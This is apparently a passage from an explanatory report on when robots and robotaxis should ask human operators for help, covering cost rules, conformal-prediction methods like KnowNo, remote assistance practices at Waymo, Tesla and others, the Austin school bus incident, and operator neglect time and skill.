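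This can involve hundreds of estimates at once. If each had an independent 10 per cent chance of being too high, at least one almost certainly would be, and a robot that picked the most promising group would tend to pick an overestimate. Bray and Cheng therefore calibrate one safety margin on the worst overestimate from each test drive, much as the route-following method uses the worst step. The robot approved a group that could not do the job in 0.95 per cent of simulated test drives, compared with the chosen limit of 10 per cent.

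Some of these estimates rest on what the robot observed during the test drive, while others depend on a model of how the motors behave at higher speeds. When the researchers made that model badly wrong, a version without a safety margin approved at least one incapable group in 34.5 per cent of episodes, compared with 1.2 per cent for a version with a margin calibrated on motors that followed the model. The guarantee did not cover this case, and the margin happened to be wide enough. For robots of nine or ten modules, larger than any in the training data, the share of correct bounds in difficult cases fell to 81.2 per cent.

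## When a robot should ask its operator

Once a robot has estimated how likely it is to be wrong, it can act anyway, ask its operator or stop. Asking makes sense only if the operator is more likely to be right than the robot, and by enough to justify the interruption.

### The cost rule

Suppose a rescue robot has to judge whether a damaged floor will carry its weight. Let p be the robot's error rate, q the operator's error rate, L the loss from an error and c the cost of asking. If the robot decides alone, its expected cost is pL. If it asks and follows the answer, the expected cost is qL + c. Asking therefore pays when

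(p − q)L > c

Suppose a wrong decision causes a loss L of 1,000 and asking the operator causes a loss c of 20. If the robot is wrong 10 per cent of the time and the operator 2 per cent, the expected loss is 100 if the robot decides alone and 20 + 20 = 40 if it asks, so it should ask. If the operator is wrong 9 per cent of the time, the expected loss from asking is 90 + 20 = 110, so the robot should decide alone even though the operator's judgment is still slightly better.

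The robot has to use its own estimate of p, which may be wrong. If it estimates p at 0.01, it calculates an expected loss of only 10 from deciding alone. Even a perfect operator could reduce that loss by at most 10, and asking adds a loss of 20, so the robot never asks. If p is really 0.10, the expected loss is 100 when the robot decides alone and would be 40 if it asked. Underestimating p therefore also stops the robot from asking for help, and the operator sees no sign that anything is wrong.

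### Waiting and stopping

Waiting for an answer adds to the penalty for asking. If each second adds 1, for instance because a survivor is running out of air, an operator who takes 30 seconds raises the penalty from 40 to 70. After a minute it reaches 100, and asking is no better than deciding alone.

Stopping is better than acting when pL is greater than the loss from stopping. If the rescue robot can back away from the floor and leave the room unsearched at a loss of 30, it should do so whenever p is above 0.03. The choice was much clearer for the Cruise robotaxi after it hit a pedestrian. If driving on with someone underneath carries a loss of 100,000 and blocking a lane carries a loss of 30, the car should stay still unless the probability that someone is underneath is below 0.0003.

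In other situations stopping is dangerous. For example, a car that stops in a freeway lane may be hit from behind. If the expected harm from stopping is 150, stopping is worse than acting on a judgment that is wrong 10 per cent of the time. Asking the operator carries some of the same risk if the car has to stop while it waits for an answer, so the car should send its question while it still has room to keep moving.

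Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, studied the timing of questions from software agents that share one person's attention. They penalize delay, interruptions and the time the person spends answering separately. An agent that has other work to do can do better by asking earlier, because the person can answer while the agent works. Similarly, a rescue robot could ask about a locked door and search the rest of the corridor while it waits.

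The agents can also look for the answer themselves and withdraw the question if they find it. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that the answer can be found, and if it can, each search has a 50 per cent chance of finding it. The first search has a 30 per cent chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 21 per cent chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 14 per cent chance. A robot that keeps circling a warm shape for a better view may face similar diminishing returns, and at some point it should ask its operator.

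### Models that ignore the price of a question

*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) applied a cost rule to a simulated robot arm that had just failed at a task. The arm had to work out the cause and choose the matching repair, such as gripping harder. A correct repair cost 1, a wrong one cost 10 more, and a question cost 3. A script simulated the person's replies, of which 80 per cent named the true cause, 15 per cent were vague and 5 per cent named a wrong cause. After a vague reply, the robot used its own diagnosis.

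With these numbers, a robot whose diagnoses are right 40 per cent of the time has an expected loss of 7.0 if it acts and 5.4 if it asks. At 80 per cent, the expected losses are 3.0 and 4.8. The two are equal at an accuracy of about 59 per cent, below which the robot should ask. This threshold rises to 82 per cent if the question itself adds 1 to the loss and falls to 24 per cent if it adds 6. If it adds 10, the robot should never ask.

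Pathak and Krishna tested six vision-language models, which answer questions about images, and none adjusted how often it asked to match the penalty for asking. Three asked every time, even when the penalty was 10, while another asked in only 19 to 29 per cent of cases, even when the penalty was low. The models' stated confidence was not useful either. On failed grasps, one model always gave its confidence as 50 out of 100 and another as 100, even when it answered that the cause could not be determined. These were fairly small open models, so stronger ones may do better. For models like these, Pathak and Krishna recommend that engineers measure accuracy on test cases and use a separate rule to determine when the robot should ask.

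The robot could also check its force sensors. The best classifier using camera images identified the cause of a failed grasp 55 per cent of the time, while one using force readings from the wrist and gripper was right 99 per cent of the time. Given a ten-line text summary of those readings, four of the six models did better than always guessing the most common cause, which none had managed from images. Checking the sensors carried a penalty of 0.5, and for four of the models it became the best choice once the penalty for asking a question was 6 or more.

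### KnowNo

The best-known method for deciding when a robot should ask does not use costs. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, introduced KnowNo for robots that use a large language model to turn spoken or written instructions into plans. Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. KnowNo works as follows:

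1. The language model lists four possible next steps, such as putting in the plastic bowl or the metal one. The program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which step is right, and the program reads off the probability it gives to each letter. Comparing single letters avoids a bias against long sentences, which tend to get lower probabilities than short ones.
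3. Conformal prediction, calibrated on 400 example scenarios, sets a threshold, and the program keeps every option whose probability reaches it.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks the person to choose. The person picks the right option, describes it if it was not listed, or halts the robot if the set does not contain it.

For tasks with several steps, KnowNo calibrates on the worst step of each task, much as Feliren and colleagues do for routes.

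Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with a simpler method that adds options, most probable first, until their total probability passes a chosen level. They tuned the simpler method to produce correct plans as often as KnowNo, then measured how often each one asked for help. In one test, an arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences, only some of which the robot knew. In the other, a mobile robot handled objects in an office kitchen.

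| Test | Method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting food | Simpler method | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting food | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen | Simpler method | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

Asking for help nearly doubled the success rate in the sorting test, but the KnowNo robot asked at least once in 92 per cent of trials. The researchers had deliberately made many of the instructions ambiguous, so a robot with clearer instructions should need less help. With GPT-3.5, an older language model that favoured the letters D and E whatever the options were, KnowNo still reached its target of 85 per cent correct plans, but it asked for help in 86 per cent of cases.

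In the kitchen, 87 per cent of plans were correct, but the robot completed only 76 per cent of tasks because it failed to carry out some correct plans. KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the robot can perform whatever step it chooses and has correctly described the objects in front of it. A perception error can therefore lead to a confident plan for the wrong object.

KnowNo uses one threshold for all tasks to target a fixed success rate, so it treats an instruction that might lead the robot to put a metal bowl in the microwave the same as one that might lead it to put an apple in the wrong drawer. If the rule for asking also weighed the harm from a mistake, the robot would ask more readily about the bowl.

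### What later methods improved

Several later methods try to reduce unnecessary questions. *Introspective Planning*, an early one from 2024, gives the planner worked examples of reasoning about uncertainty, so that its uncertainty reflects ambiguity in the instruction and not merely the difficulty of the task. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes this as separating ambiguity from difficulty. The distinction matters because a person can clear up an ambiguous instruction in a few words, but may be unable to help with a hard plan.

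*CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) changes the training of the language model itself. It penalises the model when its answer set contains both the right action and a wrong one. If the right action is missing, the penalty is close to zero and the model learns to give that action a higher probability. In a simulated grid world with six possible actions and a 95 per cent target, the robot asked for help at 9.7 per cent of steps, compared with 12.7 per cent after ordinary training. It completed 49.8 per cent of missions without help, compared with 41.2 per cent. The benefit shrank as the target became stricter. Requests fell from 3.7 to 1.0 per cent of steps at an 85 per cent target, but only from 14.4 to 13.3 per cent at a 96 per cent target.

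*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops KnowNo's assumption that the robot can carry out any plan. Its robot arm generates ten possible movements and predicts the result of each. A vision-language model describes these results in words and compares them with the instruction. Conformal prediction then selects a set of acceptable options from the movements and "none of the above", which is always included as a candidate. If the set contains a single movement, the arm performs it. If it contains several options, the arm asks a question. If it contains only "none of the above", the arm asks a person to correct its movement by hand and learns from the correction.

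In a task where the arm put a cup into one of two bins, people had to intervene for 6 per cent of the time steps with the researchers' method, 10 per cent when a person watched and stepped in at will, and 16 per cent when disagreement among several networks triggered the request. For inserting a block into a hole, the figures were 5, 6 and 26 per cent, in the same order. The researchers counted a question as one time step of human effort, which probably understates the interruption. But the measure also ignores the effort of watching the robot all the time, which their method avoids.

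Designers can also limit questions by letting the robot act when only a few options remain. Feliren and colleagues tried this with software that follows directions through buildings. Without help, it completed 71.2 per cent of routes. When it asked only if more than 15 possible moves remained, it completed 76.9 per cent, with an ask rate of 6.4 per cent. Lowering the limit to eight moves raised success to 91.1 per cent and the ask rate to 32.3 per cent. Asking whenever more than one move remained raised them to 98.8 and 68.7 per cent. Each percentage point of asking added about 0.9 points of success between no help and the 15-move limit, but only 0.2 points between the eight-move and one-move limits.

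### Does the person know the answer?

Those success rates depend on a helper who makes no mistakes. Feliren and colleagues used an error-free simulator with access to the goal and the complete map. Wang, Liu and Wang also assume correct answers, and Ren and colleagues acknowledge that KnowNo's guarantee holds only if the person helps faithfully. In the kitchen test, KnowNo asked for help in 67 per cent of tasks. If the person had chosen wrongly one time in ten, the share of correct plans would have fallen from 87 per cent to between 80 and 82 per cent, below the 85 per cent target.

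The assumption is more realistic for some questions than for others. The person who gave the instruction knows which bowl they meant, so q is close to zero. But a rescue operator asked whether a floor is safe must judge from the robot's own pictures and may do no better than the robot. Operators do get such questions wrong, as a robotaxi's remote assistant did in Austin.

An operator's average error rate can also mislead, because the robot asks about the hard cases. Suppose an operator is wrong in 0.5 per cent of easy cases and 15.5 per cent of hard ones, and one case in ten is hard. The average is 2 per cent. If the robot is wrong in 17 per cent of the hard cases, a question seems worth (0.17 − 0.02) × 1,000 = 150 if designers use the average. It is worth only (0.17 − 0.155) × 1,000 = 15, less than the cost of asking, which is 20. Designers therefore need to measure operators' error rates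 on the questions the robot will ask, with the pictures and time the operators will have.

In Pathak and Krishna's experiment, asking a simulated person who was right only 80 per cent of the time still helped, because the robot was so poor at diagnosis. Without asking, none of the four models with reported results was right more often than if it had always guessed the most common cause. When the models asked, they reached 70 to 81 per cent, roughly the person's accuracy. A robot that is right 90 per cent of the time would usually do worse by following the same person.

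### What to ask and what to show

A good question removes as much uncertainty as possible for the effort of answering it. If a person is equally likely to want any of four objects, the robot starts with 2 bits of uncertainty. A yes-or-no question that splits the objects two and two removes 1 bit, while asking about a single object removes 0.81 bits on average. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes a robot that generates several possible answers to each question and picks the question expected to most reduce its uncertainty about the person's goal.

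*Ask When It Pays* (2026), a benchmark for robots that search for a particular object, also assigns a penalty to each type of question. The penalty is larger for questions whose answers remove more uncertainty, so a robot cannot get a high score simply by asking where the object is. This suits a test of independence, but on a real mission the penalty should reflect the operator's effort, and the most informative question may be one of the quickest to answer.

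The models in Pathak and Krishna's study asked poor questions. The two examined most closely never asked openly what had gone wrong. They mostly asked the person to confirm their existing guess, even after stating that the cause could not be determined. If the guess is wrong, a plain "no" rules out only that cause. One of the two models used only seven different questions in 139 requests.

The robot also has to understand the reply. At first, the simulated person named the cause in the same words as the robot's list of options. When the researchers reworded the replies to sound like a bystander's, such as "it kept sliding right out of the fingers", one model's accuracy after asking fell from 79 to 54 per cent and another's from 77 to 48 per cent. Two other models stayed about as accurate. One model misinterpreted a reply that only half of the object was visible as meaning that the robot had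 been given the wrong name for it. Repeating the interpretation back to the operator before acting would catch some of these mistakes, but it would make the exchange longer.

Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that a list of options from conformal prediction does not show how credible each option is. An operator sees the same "person or radiator" whether the robot's probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2 or 0.5 and 0.5. They also warn that people apply the method's guarantee to the particular list in front of them, although it holds only on average. These limitations matter little to someone choosing between two of their own bowls, but a rescue operator should at least see the image, be able to reject every option, and know what the robot will do if no answer comes.

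### Repeated requests

A second question is more annoying if it comes straight after the first. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference*, the penalty for interrupting is therefore highest just after a question and falls steadily to a minimum. Suppose the penalty starts at 60 and falls by 1 each second until it reaches 20. The robot would wait a little over 15 seconds to ask a question worth 45, but would ask one worth 80 immediately. This is better than a fixed waiting period between questions, which would also delay the urgent one.

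The same rule could be a nuisance for an operator who has just looked at the robot's camera feed. A related question might be easiest to answer then, because the operator still remembers the scene. Grouping related questions would avoid a second interruption, if none of them is urgent.

### Learning when an operator is worth asking

A robot can learn when help makes a difference from records of earlier missions, instead of using values of p and q fixed in advance. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained an alert system on records of 134 simulated exploration missions to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much it would make after an operator set a new waypoint. The system sent most of its alerts when it predicted little progress without help and a lot with it, which is close to asking when p is high and q is low.

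Twenty people, mostly novices, then supervised a real four-legged robot, Boston Dynamics' Spot, while checking its object detections. Each person did three ten-minute sessions, one without alerts, one with alerts from fixed rules and one with the learned system. The fixed rules sent an alert when the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10.

| Measure | No alerts | Fixed rules | Learned alerts |
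|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by useful help | – | 47% | 63% |
| Reported workload (0 to 100) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The learned system explored more with fewer interruptions, but more than a third of its alerts did not lead to useful help. Participants trusted the robot about equally in all three sessions and rated both kinds of alert as similarly useful. Several said they found alerts most helpful while they were busy checking objects, so an alert can be well timed even if it interrupts another task.

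A robot that makes progress after an operator intervenes might have freed itself anyway, so Jiang and colleagues replayed 40 situations in simulation, with and without help. The robot explored 7.7 square metres more with help. Explored area is a narrow measure of how good the operator's answer was, though, because a waypoint that sent the robot quickly across an unsafe floor would also count as helpful.

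The system does not yet learn about each operator while working with them. The researchers leave this for later, and it would take a lot of data. An operator who is wrong 9 per cent of the time has a 15 per cent chance of answering 20 questions in a row correctly, so a short run of good answers cannot reliably distinguish them from one who is wrong 2 per cent of the time. In the example of the damaged floor, the difference between those error rates determines whether the robot should ask. The robot would also have to find out afterwards which answers were right. If it stopped asking an operator who did badly at first, it would never learn that they had improved.

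## Remote operators serving many robots

The burden of a question also depends on how many other robots need help at the same moment. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). With about one agent for every 43 cars, this works only if most cars need no help most of the time.

### How a robotaxi asks for help

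Waymo's cars drive without an agent watching and send a request when they meet something ambiguous, such as an unusual arrangement of cones. According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), the agent then sees live pictures from the car's outside cameras and a 3D view of what the software has detected. The agent can also rewind the pictures to see how the scene developed.

Most exchanges are a question and an answer, for instance about which lane the cones are meant to close. The agent can also mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane or propose a path. In one of Waymo's examples, a car and a truck meet on a narrow, blocked street. The car doesn't normally enter private driveways, but with an agent's guidance it uses one to let the truck through.

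Seven companies described their practice in letters to US Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compares the staff who assist Aurora's driverless trucks to the dispatchers who advise human truckers. If nobody answers a request, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway. At May Mobility, the car proposes a manoeuvre outside its approved behaviour, and a remote agent approves it or suggests another.

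According to Waymo's letter, a car may send a request to a remote agent as an extra safety check, even when it could confidently proceed. The car continues to drive itself while it waits, and usually resolves the question before the agent answers. Agents take seconds to answer on average, then return to a common pool to help the next car.

All seven companies say their cars can reject unsafe advice. Waymo gives the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it. This safeguard works well for dangers the car can detect itself, but it is weaker when the car needs an operator to interpret something, because the car may have no good evidence against a wrong answer.

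### When remote staff can move the car

Tesla gives its remote staff more power. They can advise the car, change its path or destination, restart its systems, lock or unlock its doors and move it a short distance forwards or backwards. As a last resort they can drive it, but according to Tesla's letter they can take control only when the car is moving at 2 miles per hour or less, and can then drive at up to 10 miles per hour. The company says this lets it move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it.

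Waymo says it has never used remote driving. It has developed a tool for moving a car that has stopped in a lane next to the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to move onto the shoulder at 2 miles per hour, with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman argues that Waymo's remote assistants are drivers "in a very real sense", even though they do not have full remote control. Whether they count as drivers affects their legal duties, but their answers to a car's questions can determine whether it moves in either case.

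A stopped car that can't be driven remotely may have to wait for someone to reach it. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that at a shooting in Austin, Texas, a police officer had to get into a Waymo car and drive it out of the way.

Remote driving, however, is much more sensitive to delays in the connection. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) cites research finding that a 300-millisecond delay could make remote driving dangerous. In that time a car travels 4.7 metres at 35 miles per hour, but only 1.3 metres at Tesla's limit of 10 miles per hour. The low limit removes much of the risk, though 1.3 metres is still enough to hit someone standing in front of the car.

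### The school bus in Austin

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of a case where an agent answered wrongly. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were extended, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop. It was daylight, with clear weather and a dry road.

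An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for an oncoming school bus. After three other cars had passed the bus, the Waymo car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then passed the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody crashed.

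The NTSB has not yet established why the agent answered "No". The prompt combined two questions, so the agent may have meant that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were not active. The drivers who ignored the bus may also have made the scene look like ordinary traffic. Separate questions about the vehicle and its signals would at least have shown which part the agent got wrong.

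Markey's office asks whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated pictures. Neither a missing licence nor a slow connection seems a likely explanation. The agent worked in Michigan, and Waymo allows only its overseas staff to work with just a foreign licence. The median one-way delay to Waymo's US centres is 150 milliseconds, and the stop arms stayed out throughout the exchange.

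The office's other question, why the car followed the advice, matters more. A car could combine an agent's answer with its own evidence instead of treating the answer as final. Suppose the software gives a 90 per cent probability that the bus's signals are active, and agents answer such questions correctly 98 per cent of the time. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is still 0.9 × 0.02 / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98), or about 16 per cent. That is far too high to drive on when children may be crossing and waiting would delay the car by perhaps a minute. A second "No" from another agent would lower it to about 0.4 per cent, if the two agents' errors were independent.

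### A software fix and further violations

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into how Waymo's cars behaved near school buses, and by January Waymo had tried to correct the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports 19 violations documented by the Austin school district and six by public schools in Atlanta. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

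Waymo told NHTSA that it had finished installing a software fix on 17 November 2025. On 10 December it filed a formal recall of 3,067 vehicles for the defect, which could make a car pass a bus after first slowing or stopping. Austin's schools still reported further incidents, including one on 14 January involving a bus on a special-needs route.

In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman writes that the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating while school buses were running, and that Waymo refused. He points out that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars or used online bus-tracking services to avoid the buses. He roughly estimates that Waymo's cars broke school bus rules perhaps ten times as often as human drivers, but does not show the calculation. The totals for Austin and Atlanta are not comparable, because Austin's buses have cameras that record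 violations, while reports from Atlanta depended on witnesses.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether Waymo's software fix was adequate and what had caused the later school bus incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes NHTSA as saying that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

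Neither statement shows how much the cars improved. If there were ten incidents in the three months before a fix and 15 in the six months after it, 60 per cent would have come after the fix, even though the monthly rate fell from 3.3 to 2.5. The absence of citations is encouraging, but a car can illegally pass a school bus without being cited, and schools are closed for much of the summer. The later incidents do show that the fix did not end the problem.

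The January case also shows why a software update might not be enough. The car stopped, as it should have, and left only after the agent answered. To prevent a repeat, Waymo would have to improve the agents' answers or limit what a single answer can make a car do.

### What the companies told the Senate

Markey's office published its findings on 31 March 2026. The table combines them with the companies' letters. Delays are one-way.

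| Company | Where agents work | Delay in milliseconds | Can staff move the vehicle directly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not disclosed | No |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140; 500 at worst | No |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 from the car, 80 back | No |
| Nuro | United States | 200 | No |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Not disclosed | Yes, at up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | 150 in the US, 250 abroad | Only a prompt to creep at 2 mph |
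| Zoox | United States | 333 at worst | No |

The office criticises the lack of a common limit on delay in remote assistance. No federal standard sets one, and the office found no research that identifies a dangerous level. Waymo argues that network quality matters more than distance. The office replies that Waymo's own delay is two-thirds longer when its agents are abroad. But the difference is only a tenth of a second, and people take seconds to answer. It would matter more if the agents were driving.

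About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines, where they must hold a local driving licence. Waymo trains them on US road rules and leaves the most complex tasks, such as responding to collisions, to a team in the United States. Markey's office regards a US licence as a basic requirement because applicants are tested on those rules. A licence is a modest safeguard, though, because driving exams do not test how well someone interprets a scene through a remote vehicle's cameras.

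Working conditions also vary. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Waymo measures how correctly and quickly its agents answer, and suspends an agent's certification after a mistake until they have retrained. If managers emphasize speed too much, agents may answer before they have looked carefully.

None of the seven companies would disclose how often their vehicles request help. Markey's office treats the figure as a measure of how autonomous the vehicles are. Waymo calls it a trade secret and says it reveals little about its software, because the cars resolve most requests before an agent answers. This is a fair objection to counting requests, but Markey also asked how often human input changed the vehicle's plan, and the companies did not disclose that either.

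Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 per cent in 2026. This suggests that its cars have become better at getting round such obstacles, but not necessarily that they ask for less help overall, because other kinds of request may have increased.

In a letter urging NHTSA to investigate, Markey (2026) accepts that remote operators "are not inherently unsafe" and may be an important backup. He also says he is working on legislation that would set standards for delays and for operators' location and qualifications, and would require companies to report on their operations (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

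### How quickly a pool of agents fills up

Request rates also determine how many agents a fleet needs. Waymo's rates are secret, so this example uses invented ones. Suppose each of 3,000 cars sends two requests an hour and each request takes an agent half a minute. Every hour, the 6,000 requests take 3,000 minutes, or 50 hours, of agents' time. If 70 agents are on duty, they are busy 71 per cent of the time (50/70).

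This leaves a comfortable margin if the requests are unrelated. When they arrive at random, a car has about a 0.5 per cent chance of having to wait for a free agent, according to a standard formula for call centres. This low figure depends on any free agent being able to take any request. If each agent served a fixed group of 43 cars, about 71 per cent of requests would have to wait, even when other agents were free.

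If the rate triples to six requests per car per hour, 300 requests arrive each minute, but the 70 agents can answer only 140. After five minutes, a new request has about 800 others ahead of it and will wait nearly six minutes. In this example, the agents can keep up with at most 2.8 requests per car per hour, only 40 per cent above the normal rate.

Fleet growth has a similar effect. Waymo's fleet had reached 4,488 vehicles by November 2026, according to Rivers. At two requests per vehicle per hour, that fleet would keep 75 agents fully occupied. Waymo says its cars need less help per mile as they improve and that it adjusts staffing accordingly, so the original 70 agents are only a reference point.

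The example leaves out cars that are parked or charging, agents who are dealing with collisions instead of ordinary questions, and requests that cars withdraw. Even so, a company that staffs for the average rate of requests can have far too few agents when many cars meet the same difficulty at once. Zoox says it monitors how busy its agents are and can transfer requests to another centre, bring in more staff or reduce the number of robotaxis available.

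### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo's cars faced a shared problem on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there. Fortune (2025) reports that some Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic lights with their hazard lights blinking. Others stopped in the middle of junctions, forcing drivers to swerve around them.

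Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns, but that a car may request confirmation from an agent. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. A spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, and the delayed answers added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service, directed cars to pull over and returned them to their depots in waves.

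A confirmation that makes sense for one car can therefore be harmful when hundreds need it at once. Each stopped car held up traffic, and Stanford CIS notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. This is hard to do if remote operators handle each car as a separate case.

Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. After the power cut, it began giving cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This seems sensible, because one fact about the power supply can replace many separate questions, but it also removes some human checks. Whether that makes the junctions more dangerous depends on how often the agents had corrected the cars, which Waymo did not publish.

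### Neglect time

Robot researchers faced the problem of divided attention long before robotaxis. Crandall and Goodrich's *Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy* describes it with a "neglect curve", which shows how a robot's effectiveness falls while its operator attends to something else. A remotely driven robot can be very effective, but it fails almost as soon as the operator turns away. A fully autonomous robot is less effective at its best but needs no attention. A robot that follows waypoints (map points chosen by the operator) is between the two, and its effectiveness falls gradually.

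When an operator neglects one robot to help another, the first robot's commands are delayed, much as they would be over a slow radio link to a robot on the Moon. Designers can therefore use similar remedies for both delays, such as letting the robot follow a list of waypoints instead of continuous steering commands.

The curve leads to a simple estimate of how many robots one person can serve. If a robot works acceptably for N minutes without attention and then needs A minutes of it, the maximum is

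(N + A) / A

If each robot works alone for four minutes and then needs one minute of attention, one operator can serve five robots. The cars in the invented example work alone for 29.5 minutes and then need half a minute, so one operator could serve 60. These are upper limits, because two robots may need help at the same time and the operator needs time to understand each new scene.

*Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams et al., 2022) cites earlier work suggesting that an operator can manage four to eight semi-autonomous robots, but often only one when driving it directly in a complex task. If each robot needs a minute of attention at a time, managing four to eight means each must work unattended for three to seven minutes, known as its neglect time.

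### Sixteen search missions

Robinson and colleagues tested how much an operator adds to a team of search robots that can explore by themselves. The robots came from a team at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, that had entered a competition run by DARPA, the US military research agency. The robots had to find objects such as ropes, helmets and dummies representing survivors, and report each one's position to within 5 metres.

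The researchers first analysed four one-hour runs in caves. Operators drove the robots remotely for less than nine minutes in total, or 3.6 per cent of the time. The teams found 16 of 44 objects, including two that the operators spotted on the map themselves. Because the operators intervened so little, the researchers wondered whether the robots needed them at all.

They then ran 12 half-hour missions on an outdoor course with two expert operators, usually with three robots. In six missions the operator could direct or drive the robots. In the other six, the robots explored alone, and the operator only checked the objects they reported.

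| Measure | Operator could direct robots | Robots explored alone |
|---|---|---|
| Objects found, out of 96 | 90 | 81 |
| Area covered (m²) | 17,714 | 15,937 |
| Distance travelled (m) | 9,455 | 8,324 |
| Safety-related events | 2 | 3 |
| Average time to first detection | 2 min 24 s | 3 min 2 s |
| Average wait before the operator reviewed a detection | 1 min 43 s | 1 min 8 s |

Most of the difference in objects found came from one pair of missions, in which an added obstacle had created a narrow passage. Without direction, the robots got stuck and found seven objects. With an operator directing them, they got through and found 14. In the other five pairs combined, the totals were 76 with direction and 74 without, though the 74 appears to include two objects that the operator reviewed after time had run out. The operator therefore helped mainly when the robots got stuck. With only two operators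 and six pairs of missions, the size of the average benefit is very uncertain.

Even when the robots explored alone, an operator had to confirm each object because their detectors produced many false alarms. Safety staff also followed every robot and could stop it in an emergency. The experiment measured the value of directing the robots but did not test how they would perform without human supervision.

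Directing robots also took attention away from checking their reports. In the first mission, a robot detected the dummy survivor after 43 seconds, but the operator did not review the picture until almost 11 minutes in. Operators rated their mental demand and effort significantly higher when they could intervene. However, the order of the missions may explain part of the difference in review times, because each operator did the directed mission first and had already seen where the objects were by the second.

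After watching the robots work alone, the operators said they trusted them more and would intervene less. One recalled an earlier cave run in which operators who didn't trust the robots took manual control and caused them to roll over, damaging their hardware. An operator with several robots has reason to leave a slow one alone for a while, because it may free itself and the others may need help more.

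Judging how long to wait before intervening seems to take experience. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, showed 27 people recordings of a simulated robot from the same CSIRO system. Each person watched the robot explore four tunnel maps and could intervene once per map by setting a waypoint. The 11 novices intervened significantly earlier than the 11 intermediate and five experienced participants, who acted closer to when the robot was truly stuck. The statistical test treated each person's four interventions as if they came from different people, so the difference is less certain than it appears.

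Novices relied on obvious signs, such as a robot that had stopped near a wall, to decide when to step in. More experienced participants gave the robot time to solve the problem. Stepping in early does little harm when an operator has one robot to watch, but an operator with eight who responds to every pause will have less time for the robots that cannot continue. Jiang and colleagues conclude that operators should be able to intervene on their own initiative and that robots should also be able to request help.

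## How well operators supervise and judge a robot

An operator who steps in at the right moment still has to know what to do next. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argued that automation makes this harder. The paper drew mainly on industrial plants and flight decks, but its argument applies equally to supervising a robot.

### What automation leaves to people

Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people with the rest. The operator therefore spends most of a shift watching, and takes over when something has gone wrong. Operators need the most skill when they take over, because a faulty process may need unusual actions. But people lose skills they do not use. According to Bainbridge, an experienced plant operator can change a setting smoothly with a few well-timed actions. After a long period of only watching, the same person may overshoot the target and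 correct too far the other way. They may then be unable to tell whether the problem is the plant or their own control of it.

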